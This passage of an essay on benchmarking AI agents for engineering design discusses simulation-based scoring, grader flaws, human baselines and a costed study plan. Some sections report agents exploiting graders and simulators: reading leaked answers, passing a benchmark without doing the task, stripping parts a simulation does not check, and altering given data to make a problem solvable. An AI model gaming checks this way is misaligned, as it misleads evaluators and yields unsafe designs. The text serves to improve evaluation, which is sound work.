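This failure is weak evidence about the best that agents can do. Customer data could not leave the company, so the agent used GPT-OSS 120B, a fairly small model that ran on a single graphics processor. The engineers were also new to agents. These conditions are realistic for a small firm, though, so the study is useful evidence of what such a firm might experience in its first weeks of using agents. However, the team leader graded the solutions alone and knew which ones had involved the agent.

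### Does success on a hard case carry over?

Flyvbjerg argues that a well-chosen case can support a general conclusion, not only refute one as the black swan did. In one of his examples, a clinic that wanted to know whether industrial solvents cause brain damage chose to study a workplace that followed every safety rule. If workers suffered damage there, workers at less careful firms probably did too. He calls this a critical case. For agents, a critical case would be a job so hard that success implies success on easier ones, or so easy that failure implies failure on harder ones.

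This reasoning depends on knowing which cases are harder, and Flyvbjerg admits that he once misjudged this. He chose the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there. He reasoned that if planning gave way to political power in Aalborg, it would probably do so anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the research, he discovered that the local business lobby was also unusually strong.

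With agents, the mistake is even easier to make, because what is hard for an engineer may be easy for an agent, and vice versa. The agents in the shadow evaluations could repair crashing machines but could not keep to a nine-page limit. Fares and Herbold expected their agent to do best on the three tasks most similar to ones a language model had handled in their earlier research, but it did worst on those. The earlier tests had used small, isolated changes, while the real tasks required many changes that had to work together.

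Flyvbjerg also cites the demonstration that a piece of lead and a feather fall at the same speed in a vacuum. One demonstration is enough because the result will be the same every time. An agent may get different results on the same task, so even a perfectly chosen case needs several runs.

Critics also say that researchers tend to find what they expect in a case study. Flyvbjerg replies that close contact with a case usually forces researchers to change their minds. His evidence is mostly what case researchers report about themselves, but the studies of agents give his claim some support. Fares and Herbold did not expect their agent to do so badly, and most of the forecasters in the shadow evaluations were wrong about the engineering. Explaining a failure leaves more room for bias than recording it. Kirgis's coauthors explained the same events differently, as a lack of creativity, poor reasoning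 or an inability to let go of an early idea. It helps if researchers start out with different views, and AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes the wider team as having "a range of expectations" about AI.

Evaluators can make a critical case more reliable by comparing two versions of the same job instead of two different jobs. For the factory fan with failing bearings, the brief written a year later contains most of the diagnosis. An agent that repeatedly fails with that brief will almost certainly fail with the original request, which requires the same knowledge plus an investigation. An agent that succeeds with the original request should also succeed with the later brief. Neither result would be much evidence of whether the agent could do a different job, such as choosing a pump.

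## Scoring the design instead of its resemblance to the expert's

When an agent's design is detailed enough to simulate, evaluators can test whether it works instead of deciding whether it matches the expert's. A good design that a strict matching rule would reject can then get full credit. The expert solution still proves that the problem has an answer. This method requires more detail from the agent than the invented study did, because a proposal such as "use a peristaltic pump" has no dimensions to simulate.

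### Simulation, rules, cost and bounds

A simulation estimates how a design would behave. To grade a tank's temperature controller, for instance, a program can run the controller on a model of the tank and measure how quickly the temperature settles and how far it overshoots the target. Other requirements come from building codes and safety rules. In one electrical task from *PLE*, the agent chooses cables for 32 circuits, and every cable has to carry its current safely without losing too much voltage.

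Designs that meet every rule can still differ in quality. Han and colleagues give the example of two wiring plans that pass the same code checks, although one costs over 20% more to install. Evaluators can therefore measure cost, weight or energy use as well.

A design's cost is hard to interpret unless evaluators know how low it could go. A lower bound is a cost that no compliant design can beat. Suppose a cable has to connect two machines 40 metres apart, and the cheapest cable the code allows costs $10 a metre. No route is shorter than a straight line, so no compliant design can cost less than $400. If a wall is in the way, the cheapest possible route might cost $460, and no design could reach the bound. But the bound doesn't depend on the expert's design, so evaluators can use it even when that design is mediocre.

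### How engineers and agents wrote 85 tasks

Han and colleagues at Google combined these methods in *PLE*, published in October 2026. Its 85 tasks come from mechanical (30), electrical (27), civil (18) and structural engineering (10). Each task includes a folder of project files, 61 on average, some outdated or irrelevant. The agent has to produce the files an engineer would issue, such as calculations, drawings or a 3D model.

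Practising engineers wrote 44 of the tasks from start to finish. In one, a colleague asks the agent to correct a construction cost estimate. The agent must compare the estimate with the drawings, apply the stated pricing rules and write a memo with the new total. The engineers also wrote a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each task. Here, stating the correct subtotal of $1,303,717.70 has a weight of 10, while points of presentation have a weight of 1. Claude Opus 5.5 reads the agent's files and judges which criteria they meet. This half of *PLE* still compares the agent's answers with an expert's, which is reasonable when the rules lead to a single correct total.

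For the other 41 tasks, engineers described a problem, its constraints and a way to check the result, and AI agents built much of each task. A "creator" agent gathered real documents, wrote the task, and built a grading program and a reference design. A "solver" agent then attempted the task, usually three times, without access to the grader or the reference. If the solver's average score was too high, the creator made the task harder. After an independent audit of the reference answers, engineers reviewed each task and could make it harder still, for an average payment of $3,157.

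In one of these 41 tasks, the agent has to route cable trays, power lines, chilled-water pipes and sprinklers through the space above 128 equipment cabinets in a hall. A program checks the 3D model for collisions and safe clearances and measures the length of the routes, so many different layouts could score well.

### The scoring formula

For most of the 41 co-authored tasks, the grading program scores each item in the deliverable and averages the results. The score for an item is

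s = 0.4p + 0.6GO′

- p is the share of all constraints that the design meets, from 0 to 1.
- G is 1 if the design meets every hard constraint and 0 if it breaks any of them.
- O′ measures how good the design is, from 0 to 1.

The constraints average about 30 per task. The hard ones concern safety and feasibility, while the soft ones concern documentation and conventions.

When the goal is the cheapest compliant design, the program first calculates O = c_bound/c, where c is the cost of the agent's design and c_bound is a proven lower bound. It then compares O with O_naive, the value for a compliant design that nobody has tried to optimise:

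O′ = (O − O_naive) / (1 − O_naive)

Results below 0 count as 0. If a task has no naive design, O_naive is 0.

In an invented example, the bound is 100, a naive design costs 150, the expert's costs 125 and the agent's costs 120. All three designs meet every constraint. For the agent's design, O is 100/120 = 0.833, O′ is (0.833 − 0.667)/(1 − 0.667) = 0.5, and s is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70.

| Design | Cost | O | O′ | s |
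|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 150 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Expert's | 125 | 0.800 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Agent's | 120 | 0.833 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The agent scores higher than the expert, although its design is different and a matching rule would have recorded a miss.

Suppose there are 20 constraints and the agent's design breaks a hard one because one of its cables is too thin for the current. Then p is 0.95, G is 0 and s falls to 0.38. If the design had instead broken a soft constraint, for example by leaving out a reference to the code, s would have been 0.68.

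Without the gate G, agents could score well by breaking safety rules to save money. If the thin cable brought the cost down to 105, the design would still score 0.38 with the gate, but without it the design would score 0.89, well above the expert's 0.64.

The formula gives the unsafe design 0.38, only slightly less than the naive design's 0.40, even though a firm could use the naive design and not the unsafe one. A perfect score may also be impossible. If the cheapest possible compliant design costs 110, the highest achievable score is 0.84.

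### Most constraints met, few usable designs

Han and colleagues tested 14 models in 86 combinations of model and harness. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code did best, averaging 50.6%. GPT 6 Astra in Codex came second among the models with 48.3%, at $9.15 per task, about half the cost. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 45.2% and Gemini 4 Argon 43.2%, each in its best harness, while the four weakest models stayed below 7%. The choice of harness changed Claude Opus 5.5's score by at most 3.3 points.

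Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code did best in civil engineering (69.9%) and worst in mechanical engineering (40.5%). It scored zero in only 11 of its 255 runs, but half of its task scores were below 43.5%. The study includes no scores for human engineers, so it does not show how far these results are from expert performance.

This agent lost the most points for breaking hard constraints. On the co-authored tasks, the items in its deliverables met 91% of their constraints on average, but only 41.3% of the items met every hard constraint. The second figure can be so much lower because one violation is enough to make a design unusable. If a design had nine hard constraints and the agent had an independent 91% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all nine only 43% of the time.

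Much of the agent's score therefore comes from the formula's credit for partial compliance. The agent averaged 48.0% on the co-authored tasks, and roughly 36 of those points came from the first term (0.4 × 91%). If designs that broke a hard constraint had scored zero, the average would have been about 28% at most. The last two figures are approximate, partly because four of the 41 tasks use other formulas.

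Earlier systems had even more trouble with feasibility. In *EngiAgent*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) collected 53 open-ended engineering problems and tested systems built on models from 2024 and 2025. Methods that answered by writing code produced numerical results for 62% of the problems but feasible solutions for only 6%. Common errors included changing the given data to make the problem solvable and proposing designs that exceeded the physical capacity of the equipment. The team's own system, which used separate agents for modelling, checking and solving, found feasible solutions to 75% of the problems with its best model.

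### EngDesign, Frontier-Eng and EngiWorld

EngDesign (Guo et al., 2025), Frontier-Eng (2026) and EngiWorld also score designs by what they do. A benchmark is near saturation when the best agents score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Designs that break a hard constraint | Best result | Near saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngDesign | 101 | Fail, but may earn partial credit | 34.4% passed | Unclear, since the models date from 2024 and 2025 |
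| *Frontier-Eng* | 47 | Do not count | Beat the starting design on 97.9% of tasks | Yes, on this measure |
| *EngiWorld* | 1,301 | Score zero | 44.7 out of 100 | No |
| *PLE* | 85 | Lose credit for quality on most co-authored tasks | 50.6% | No |

EngDesign covers nine fields, including structures, robotics and computer chips. A model submits parameters or code in a fixed format, and a program simulates the design. Each task has a reference design to prove that the requirements can be met, but the model's answer does not have to resemble it. Each task is worth 100 points, and designs can earn partial credit, such as 20 points for a stable controller that meets only some of its performance targets. OpenAI's o3 had the highest pass rate, 34.4%, and no model solved any of the five tasks on analogue chips.

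Han and colleagues describe existing engineering benchmarks as close to saturation, but their figures are for *Frontier-Eng* and EngiBench (a set of textbook-style problems), not EngDesign.

*Frontier-Eng* gives the agent a working but simple design to improve. In the main experiment, the agent had 100 attempts per task. After each one, a program reported whether the design met the hard constraints and how well it performed, and only the best feasible design counted. The frequency of improvements was roughly inversely proportional to the number of attempts so far. At that rate, the first ten attempts would produce more improvements than the next 90, so even allowing many more attempts would add little.

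The 97.9% means that the best agent beat the starting design on 46 of 47 tasks, which is a low standard. In the cost example, a design at 149 would beat the naive one at 150, but *PLE*'s formula would give it only 0.41. The benchmark's main measure is each model's average rank among the nine models tested. Ranks cannot saturate, since some model always comes first, but they do not show whether the winning design is good. They also depend on chance. GPT-5.4 had an average rank of 5.68 in its first set of runs and 3.54 in a repeat, which moved it from the lower part of the table to first place.

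*EngiWorld* tests how agents use 26 professional engineering programs. Gao and colleagues ran seven models on 306 of its tasks. All seven scored zero on 129 tasks, and all seven solved only 30. On the design optimisation tasks, a design must meet every engineering constraint before it earns any points for quality. Of 231 runs on these tasks, 169 scored zero, 53 earned partial credit and nine earned full credit.

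Many of these tasks score quality on a scale from a baseline design to an improved reference design, and any design better than the reference gets the same full mark as the reference. In the cost example, if the expert's design at 125 were the reference, it and the agent's design at 120 would both score 1. Scoring designs by their distance from a proven bound gives the two different scores.

### What a simulation leaves out

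An optimising agent tends to exploit whatever the simulation omits. If a program checks a bracket's strength but not its vibration, the agent may remove the metal that kept the bracket from shaking, and its score will rise. When an agent's design beats the expert's, evaluators should find out why the expert spent more. In the cost example, the expert may have paid the extra 5 to leave space for maintenance, which nobody had listed as a constraint.

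A more detailed simulation can reveal some of these problems, as it did for the stent in the previous section. *Frontier-Eng* has two tasks on charging a battery quickly without damaging it, one with a simplified battery simulation and the other with a more detailed one. GPT-5.4 ranked first of nine models on both, but Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second on the simplified version and last on the detailed one. Chance or other differences between the tasks may explain part of Claude's drop, but it shows the risk of relying on a single simulator.

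Evaluators can check the final design with a second simulator hidden from the agent. Where possible, they can also build and test a few designs, including some with middling scores. If the scores are meaningful, designs that score better should also perform better in physical tests.

### Passing a check without doing the work

An agent can also get a high score by exploiting the grading program. *Frontier-Eng* guards against this by preventing agents from editing the grader or its reference data, and by running their designs in temporary folders that contain only permitted files. The scores come from the grader's own records, so an agent cannot raise its score by writing a high number into a results file. Some graders vary the test inputs, which makes it harder to tailor a design to one test.

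Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers tasks, grading and reporting, to help evaluators find such weaknesses. Its main requirement for tasks is that an agent should be able to solve them if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to test. For grading, the main requirement is that a passing result should mean the agent completed the task. Of the ten popular benchmarks Zhu and colleagues assessed, seven had flawed tasks, seven had flawed grading, and all ten had gaps in their reporting.

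| Benchmark | Subject | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | An agent could score 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics processors | Incomplete tests overstated the share of correct solutions by 31 percentage points |
| WebArena | Tasks on websites | Faulty text comparisons overstated performance by 5.2% |
| CVE-Bench | Cybersecurity | Applying the checklist reduced an overestimate by 33 percentage points |

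KernelBench had left correct answers in the graphics processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them. The checklist also warns against test inputs that do not affect the output. For example, ReLU, a common function in machine learning, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so a program that always returns zero will pass if every test input is negative.

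The checklist recommends writing a program that solves each task, to prove the task is possible. It also suggests examining surprising results in trial runs. If agents fail the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on the hard ones, the hard ones may have a shortcut. Engineering evaluators can also submit the unchanged starting design, which should earn no credit for improvement.

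### Weights and preferences

Even a grader that nobody can cheat reflects its authors' priorities. One task in *Frontier-Eng* asks for a program to control the computing load, cooling and battery of a data centre. The score in each of four scenarios is

100 × √(0.85 × carbon reduction + 0.15 × water reduction) − 5 × dropped jobs − 0.5 × overdue jobs

with a minimum of zero. A controller that cuts carbon emissions by 20% and saves no water scores 41, if it completes every job on time. One that cuts water use by 20% and saves no carbon scores 17. A data centre in a desert might prefer the second controller. Its operators might also disagree that dropping one job is as bad as finishing ten late.

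Rubrics involve similar choices, and the model that applies them may add its own bias. Han and colleagues regraded some runs with Gemini 4 Argon in place of Claude Opus 5.5. On the rubric tasks in Claude Code, this raised Gemini 4 Argon's score by 3.6 points and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.3, which suggests that each judge slightly favoured its own runs. This 2.3-point difference is small next to the gap of more than seven points between the two models across all tasks, but it could change the order of two closely matched agents.

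Evaluators can limit the effect of these choices by publishing each part of the score separately. For a design task, readers could then see what share of designs met every hard constraint and what those designs cost, and apply their own weights. If two agents swap ranks under other reasonable weights, the evaluators have little basis for calling one of them better.

### Work that passes the tests but not the reviewer

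Software developers have the most evidence on whether work that passes automatic checks is good enough to use. A maintainer reviews each proposed change to a project and decides whether to merge it. METR's *Research Update* from August 2025 was an early comparison of tests with this standard, using 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the original developers' tests in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge.

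All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had faulty or missing documentation. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing change. The original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3 hours on average, so the agent's work might still have saved time. Four passing changes are too few to establish what share would be ready to merge, since the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 60%. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and they knew that an agent had written the code.

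In March 2026, METR published a blind study in which real maintainers reviewed changes written by five AI models. On average, the adjusted share of changes the maintainers would merge was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. The newer models' remaining faults were less serious. For instance, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many failures shifted from failed tests to poor code quality alone. METR expects that better instructions could fix many of these problems and does not treat the gap as a limit on what agents can do.

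A code change passes the FrontierCode benchmark only if it meets the conditions a maintainer would require before merging it. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which Cognition released in June. Cognition makes the coding agent Devin, so it has an interest in how such tests work. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects created 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They divided their criteria into blockers, which would stop them from merging a change, and less serious points such as style. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted score.

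Some of the blockers check more than whether the code works. One requires the agent's own tests to fail on the original faulty code, because a test that passes there would not detect the fault. Another limits which files the agent may change. A language model adapts the maintainers' tests to the agent's code so that good solutions are not rejected over details such as a function's name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the 50 hardest.

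Some blockers are debatable. In one task, a single function had to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, but the change failed because a later edit to the function could send the first line to a different place from the rest. A maintainer might reasonably reject the change for this, but another might merge it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing a rubric is "inherently subjective".

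An updated version still gives zero to any change that fails a blocker. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, it also gives zero to runs in which the agent looked up a solution online. Epoch AI reports each model's score on a subset of 100 tasks.

In engineering, the equivalent of merging is a licensed engineer signing a design. Evaluators could ask engineers which faults would make them refuse to sign and treat those faults as hard constraints. They could also borrow the "hack report" from Lu and colleagues, in which each task's author tries to get a passing score with a deliberately bad solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes.

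For the factory fan with failing bearings, the bad solution might be a grounding ring that does not touch the shaft, and the valid alternative might be an insulated bearing. Gao and colleagues did part of this for *EngiWorld*, whose graders accepted all 85 alternative solutions in their audit and rejected all 42 defective submissions. But the defective ones were either empty or reported results without a design, so they were much easier to catch than a plausible design with one dangerous fault.

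## Comparing agents with engineers under equal conditions

An agent's design that meets every hard constraint may be better or worse than what most engineers would have produced. To find out, evaluators need a human baseline, meaning the results of people who attempt the same cases, and an archived expert solution is a poor substitute.

### What the archive leaves out

The engineer who fitted the grounding ring to the factory fan whose bearings kept failing could inspect the fan, question the maintenance crew and cut a bearing open. She may have had three weeks, and she may have preferred a ring because a technician could fit it without stopping production for long. An agent gets a folder of files and perhaps an hour. If its proposal is worse than hers, the reason could be missing information. Its proposal could also look better because nobody told the agent that production could not stop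 for long.

The archive also keeps only the final answer. It doesn't record the ideas she tried first, the colleague who caught a mistake in her calculations, or the other engineers who would have solved the problem differently or given up.

*Buildrix* compared agents with engineers under unequal conditions. On eight building-engineering jobs, agents averaged 78 points out of 100 and engineers 84. Each job had only one engineer, the person who had contributed it, so the results don't show how another engineer would have done. The engineers were also scored on work they had already finished, and a job entered the benchmark only if this work passed every threshold. This guaranteed the engineers a 100% success rate, compared with 79% for the agents' runs. On two jobs the engineers scored only 27 and 56, and they passed because the thresholds were close to those scores.

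The comparison of working time has a similar problem. An agent's run took nine minutes on average and cost $0.58, while the engineers reported 8 to 160 hours per job. The engineers' hours probably include finding out what the job required. The agents received a structured request that already specified this, which took each contributor a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of clarification with a language model to prepare. When agents worked from the contributors' original requests instead, their mean score fell from 75 to 27 and their success rate from 76% to 5%. Often the engineering was reasonable but the format was wrong, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones, where a human colleague could have asked which format was wanted.

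### Advice that lowered the score

Evaluators must also decide how much advice to give each side. The contributors to *Buildrix* wrote down whatever they thought would help an agent, including procedures, common mistakes and sample code. When agents received this expert advice, their mean score fell from 77 to 74 and their success rate from 79% to 68%.

One job, modelling a heat pump, suggests why. In 15 of 18 runs with the contributor's method, the agent followed it step by step and got the contributor's score of 94.4. In 11 runs, the agent instead examined the model's errors at each outdoor temperature, found a cold-weather operating mode the contributor had missed, and scored at least 99.5.

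The overall drop in scores is weak evidence that advice does harm. Scores fell on six jobs and rose on two, and a split at least that uneven would happen 29% of the time if the advice made no difference. The heat-pump runs are more instructive. They suggest that an evaluator who supplies the expert's method may limit the agent to the expert's result. A fair brief gives agents and engineers the same requirements and lets them choose the method.

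### Engineers who start from scratch

RE-Bench, a 2024 test of machine-learning engineering, was an early model for a better comparison. According to *Buildrix*, it had seven tasks and a human baseline from 61 experts, who each worked for eight hours. That averages more than eight experts per task, enough to show how widely experts differ.

HCAST followed in 2025 with 189 software tasks and 563 timed attempts by people, which let evaluators express a task's difficulty in hours of human work. *Buildrix* cites evaluations from early 2026 in which agents succeeded on about half of the software tasks that take skilled engineers around 12 hours. Whether that is worse than an engineer depends on how often engineers fail at the same tasks. On WebArena, a set of website tasks, the graduate students who served as the human baseline completed only 78%.

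Evaluators should define "expert" before they recruit participants. Doria and colleagues, for example, compared their agents with the ten highest-rated of 48 people, a much higher standard than the typical participant. Anyone who claims that an agent equals experts should specify whether they mean the average qualified engineer or the best one available.

The time limit can determine whether an agent or an engineer scores higher. An agent may produce a decent design in minutes and then improve it very little, while an engineer may spend the first two hours reading drawings. A one-hour limit would favour the agent, and a one-week limit might favour the engineer. Evaluators can save the work of both at one, four and eight hours and grade all three versions, so that the result does not depend on a single cutoff.

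The agents and the engineers also both need working tools. In *Buildrix*, the GPT agents' environment had no network access, so they could not reach the weather service that one job depended on. An engineer would have asked the IT department for access. Running a practice case first should catch such faults before they affect the results.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* has rules for reporting human baselines that also suit engineering, and the invented study follows none of them. Evaluators should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the evaluators recruited them. They should also describe the test conditions and any important differences from the AI's test. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one was inappropriate or impractical and give readers another point of reference.

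### Blind comparisons by professionals

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI asked professionals to compare work by models and people. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. People with at least four years' experience in an occupation, and 14 on average, wrote the tasks from their own work and supplied the finished product. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation read the request and ranked the unlabelled work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. This method needs no matching rule, and a model can win with a design unlike anything in the archive.

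For a single engineering occupation, though, the evidence is limited. The graded subset has five tasks per occupation, the same number of cases as the invented study. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, which gives nine comparisons per task but doesn't increase the number of tasks.

The blinding was imperfect too, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Two graders agreed 71% of the time, and such disagreement pulls every result toward an even split. If graders err independently and there are no ties, 71% agreement means each picks the better work about 82% of the time. An agent whose work was better on 20% of tasks would then appear to win 31%.

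The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional's work in 47.6% of comparisons. Because ties count in the model's favor, a model as good as the professional would score above 50%. If 20% of comparisons are ties and each side wins 40%, the model scores 60%.

The scores have since risen far above that level. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7, again counting wins and ties together. GPT-5.5 therefore lost 15.1% of its comparisons, and its wins would only equal its losses if about 70% of the comparisons were ties. This is strong evidence that models can match or beat an individual professional on clearly specified desk work.

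*GDPval* is weaker evidence about whole engineering jobs. It leaves out tasks that need proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication with other people. In the 2025 tests, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours, and their win rates declined steadily as tasks got longer. GPT-5 also did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their length, removing details such as where to find the data. The professional in each comparison had also written the task, and so knew the background better than a newcomer would.

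More recent results do not settle how agents compare with people. OpenAI's announcement of its September model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives no *GDPval* score. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses the same tasks but ranks models only against one another, not against human professionals. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with a rating of 1866, on a scale that sets one DeepSeek model at 1600.

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a firm might save. A professional took 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast. But someone has to check the model's work, which took the graders 109 minutes. If the professional redoes every task on which GPT-5's version is not better, the work goes only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. Even if GPT-5 had won every comparison, checking would have limited the speedup to about 3.6 times. These figures assume that a professional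 always spends as long on checking as the graders did, but practice would probably make checking faster.

### Engineers with and without an agent

A firm that wants to give its engineers an agent needs to know whether they work faster or better with it. Researchers can test this with a randomised trial, in which they decide at random, for each task, whether an engineer may use the agent. Whether the agent helps doesn't depend only on whether it is as good as an engineer. An agent that is much worse may still save time on dull work, and engineers may lose time with an equally good agent if checking its work takes as long as doing the task themselves.

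*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial run at METR. Sixteen developers listed real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. Listing the tasks first matters because AI can lead people to split work into more pieces or write longer code, so the number of finished tasks or lines of code may rise without any gain in productivity.

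Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had forecast a reduction of nearly 40%. The developers mainly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models considered state of the art in the first half of 2025. Becker and colleagues warned that the result applied to experienced developers on large, familiar projects and that later models might reverse it.

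A second trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). METR believes that the true savings are larger, because the trial was losing the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they held back certain tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden.

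METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Time also became difficult to measure because some developers ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, or fixed tasks that participants do not choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI on either every task or none. This would stop developers from withholding tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect.

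Asking people how much AI helps them is cheaper than running a trial but unreliable, as the first trial showed. In a May survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI made them three times as fast (the median answer) and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew that people's earlier estimates had not matched the measured results.

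There is much less evidence from other branches of engineering. Fares and Herbold studied robot programmers and found that experience with AI mattered more for success with the agent than experience in robotics. Results also improved between the two days, so testing only one early session would have missed part of the effect. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues watched two engineers use their agent in fundamentally different ways, and they propose a controlled study in which each engineer works both with and without it.

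### A plan to replace the invented study

Suppose a group of firms wants to test the invented study's claim of expert-level performance properly. The group asks whether the agent's rate of acceptable designs is at most ten percentage points below that of qualified engineers. A design is acceptable if it meets every hard constraint and an independent engineer would sign it.

The group draws 80 cases at random from a list of recent, unpublished jobs. Three engineers attempt each case, and the agent attempts it five times. The engineers have at least five years' experience in the field and have never seen the job. They get the same brief, files and simulators as the agent, and a limit of eight hours. Forty engineers take six cases each, working without AI in supervised sessions. They receive $150 an hour, because METR's experience suggests that low pay would drive away the people who rely on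 AI most.

An assistant puts all the designs into one template and removes names and other clues to their source. Two engineers who did not take part then grade each design, and a third settles disagreements. The graders also guess whether a person or an agent made each design. If they are usually right, the blinding has failed. The graders assess the archived expert solution the same way, without knowing which one it is.

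The plan uses Han and colleagues' figures from *PLE* as a guide to the cost of a case and of an agent run. It allows an hour to grade each design, less than the 109 minutes in *GDPval*, because graders work faster once they know a case.

| Item | Full study | Smaller study |
|---|---|---|
| Cases, at $4,663 | 80: $373,040 | 20: $93,260 |
| Engineers' attempts, at $1,200 | 240 (3 per case): $288,000 | 40 (2 per case): $48,000 |
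| Agent runs, at $17.18 | 400 (5 per case): $6,872 | 60 (3 per case): $1,031 |
| Blind gradings, at $150 | 1,440: $216,000 | 240: $36,000 |
| Total | about $884,000 | about $178,000 |

These totals exclude administration and the third grader. The agent accounts for less than 1% of the full study's cost, and engineers' time accounts for nearly all the rest.

The number of cases comes from a non-inferiority calculation with 80% power. It assumes that both sides produce acceptable designs 80% of the time, that results vary between cases as much as they did for the invented agent with strong and weak kinds of work, and that the agent's and the engineers' success rates on a case correlate at 0.5. If all attempts were independent, 72 cases would be enough. The other eight are needed because each engineer contributes six attempts. The group should check these assumptions in a pilot with a few cases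 before committing the full budget.

Before the first run, the group registers the plan, including the ten-point margin. Every attempt counts, and an engineer or agent that runs out of time without a usable design fails that attempt. For each case, the analysts subtract the engineers' success rate from the agent's, then average the differences over all cases. Their confidence interval has to account for variation among both the cases and the engineers. It would extend about seven points to either side, so the agent could pass only if its average success rate was no more than about three points below the engineers'.

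The analysts could also count how often the engineers' designs match the archived solution and compare that rate with the agent's, a comparison the invented study lacks. The grades for the archived solutions would show whether matching them indicates a good design.

To learn whether the agent helps engineers, the group could add 240 attempts in which engineers use it, randomly assigning who uses it on which case. These would cost another $360,000, including grading. The engineers would need training and practice with the agent first, or the trial would mostly measure how they perform with an unfamiliar tool.

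The smaller study keeps the random draw, the fresh engineers and the blind grading, with ten engineers taking four cases each. It would estimate the agent's own success rate to within about 14 points and would have an 80% chance of detecting a 25-point gap between the agent and the engineers. It would also produce 60 complete runs for engineers to read, which should be enough to identify the agent's most common mistakes. It could not support a claim of parity within ten points, because even if the agent and the engineers did equally well, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −15 to +15 points. Leaving out the engineers' attempts would reduce the cost to about $118,000. The firms would still learn roughly how often the agent's designs were acceptable, but could no longer compare that figure with engineers' results from the same brief.
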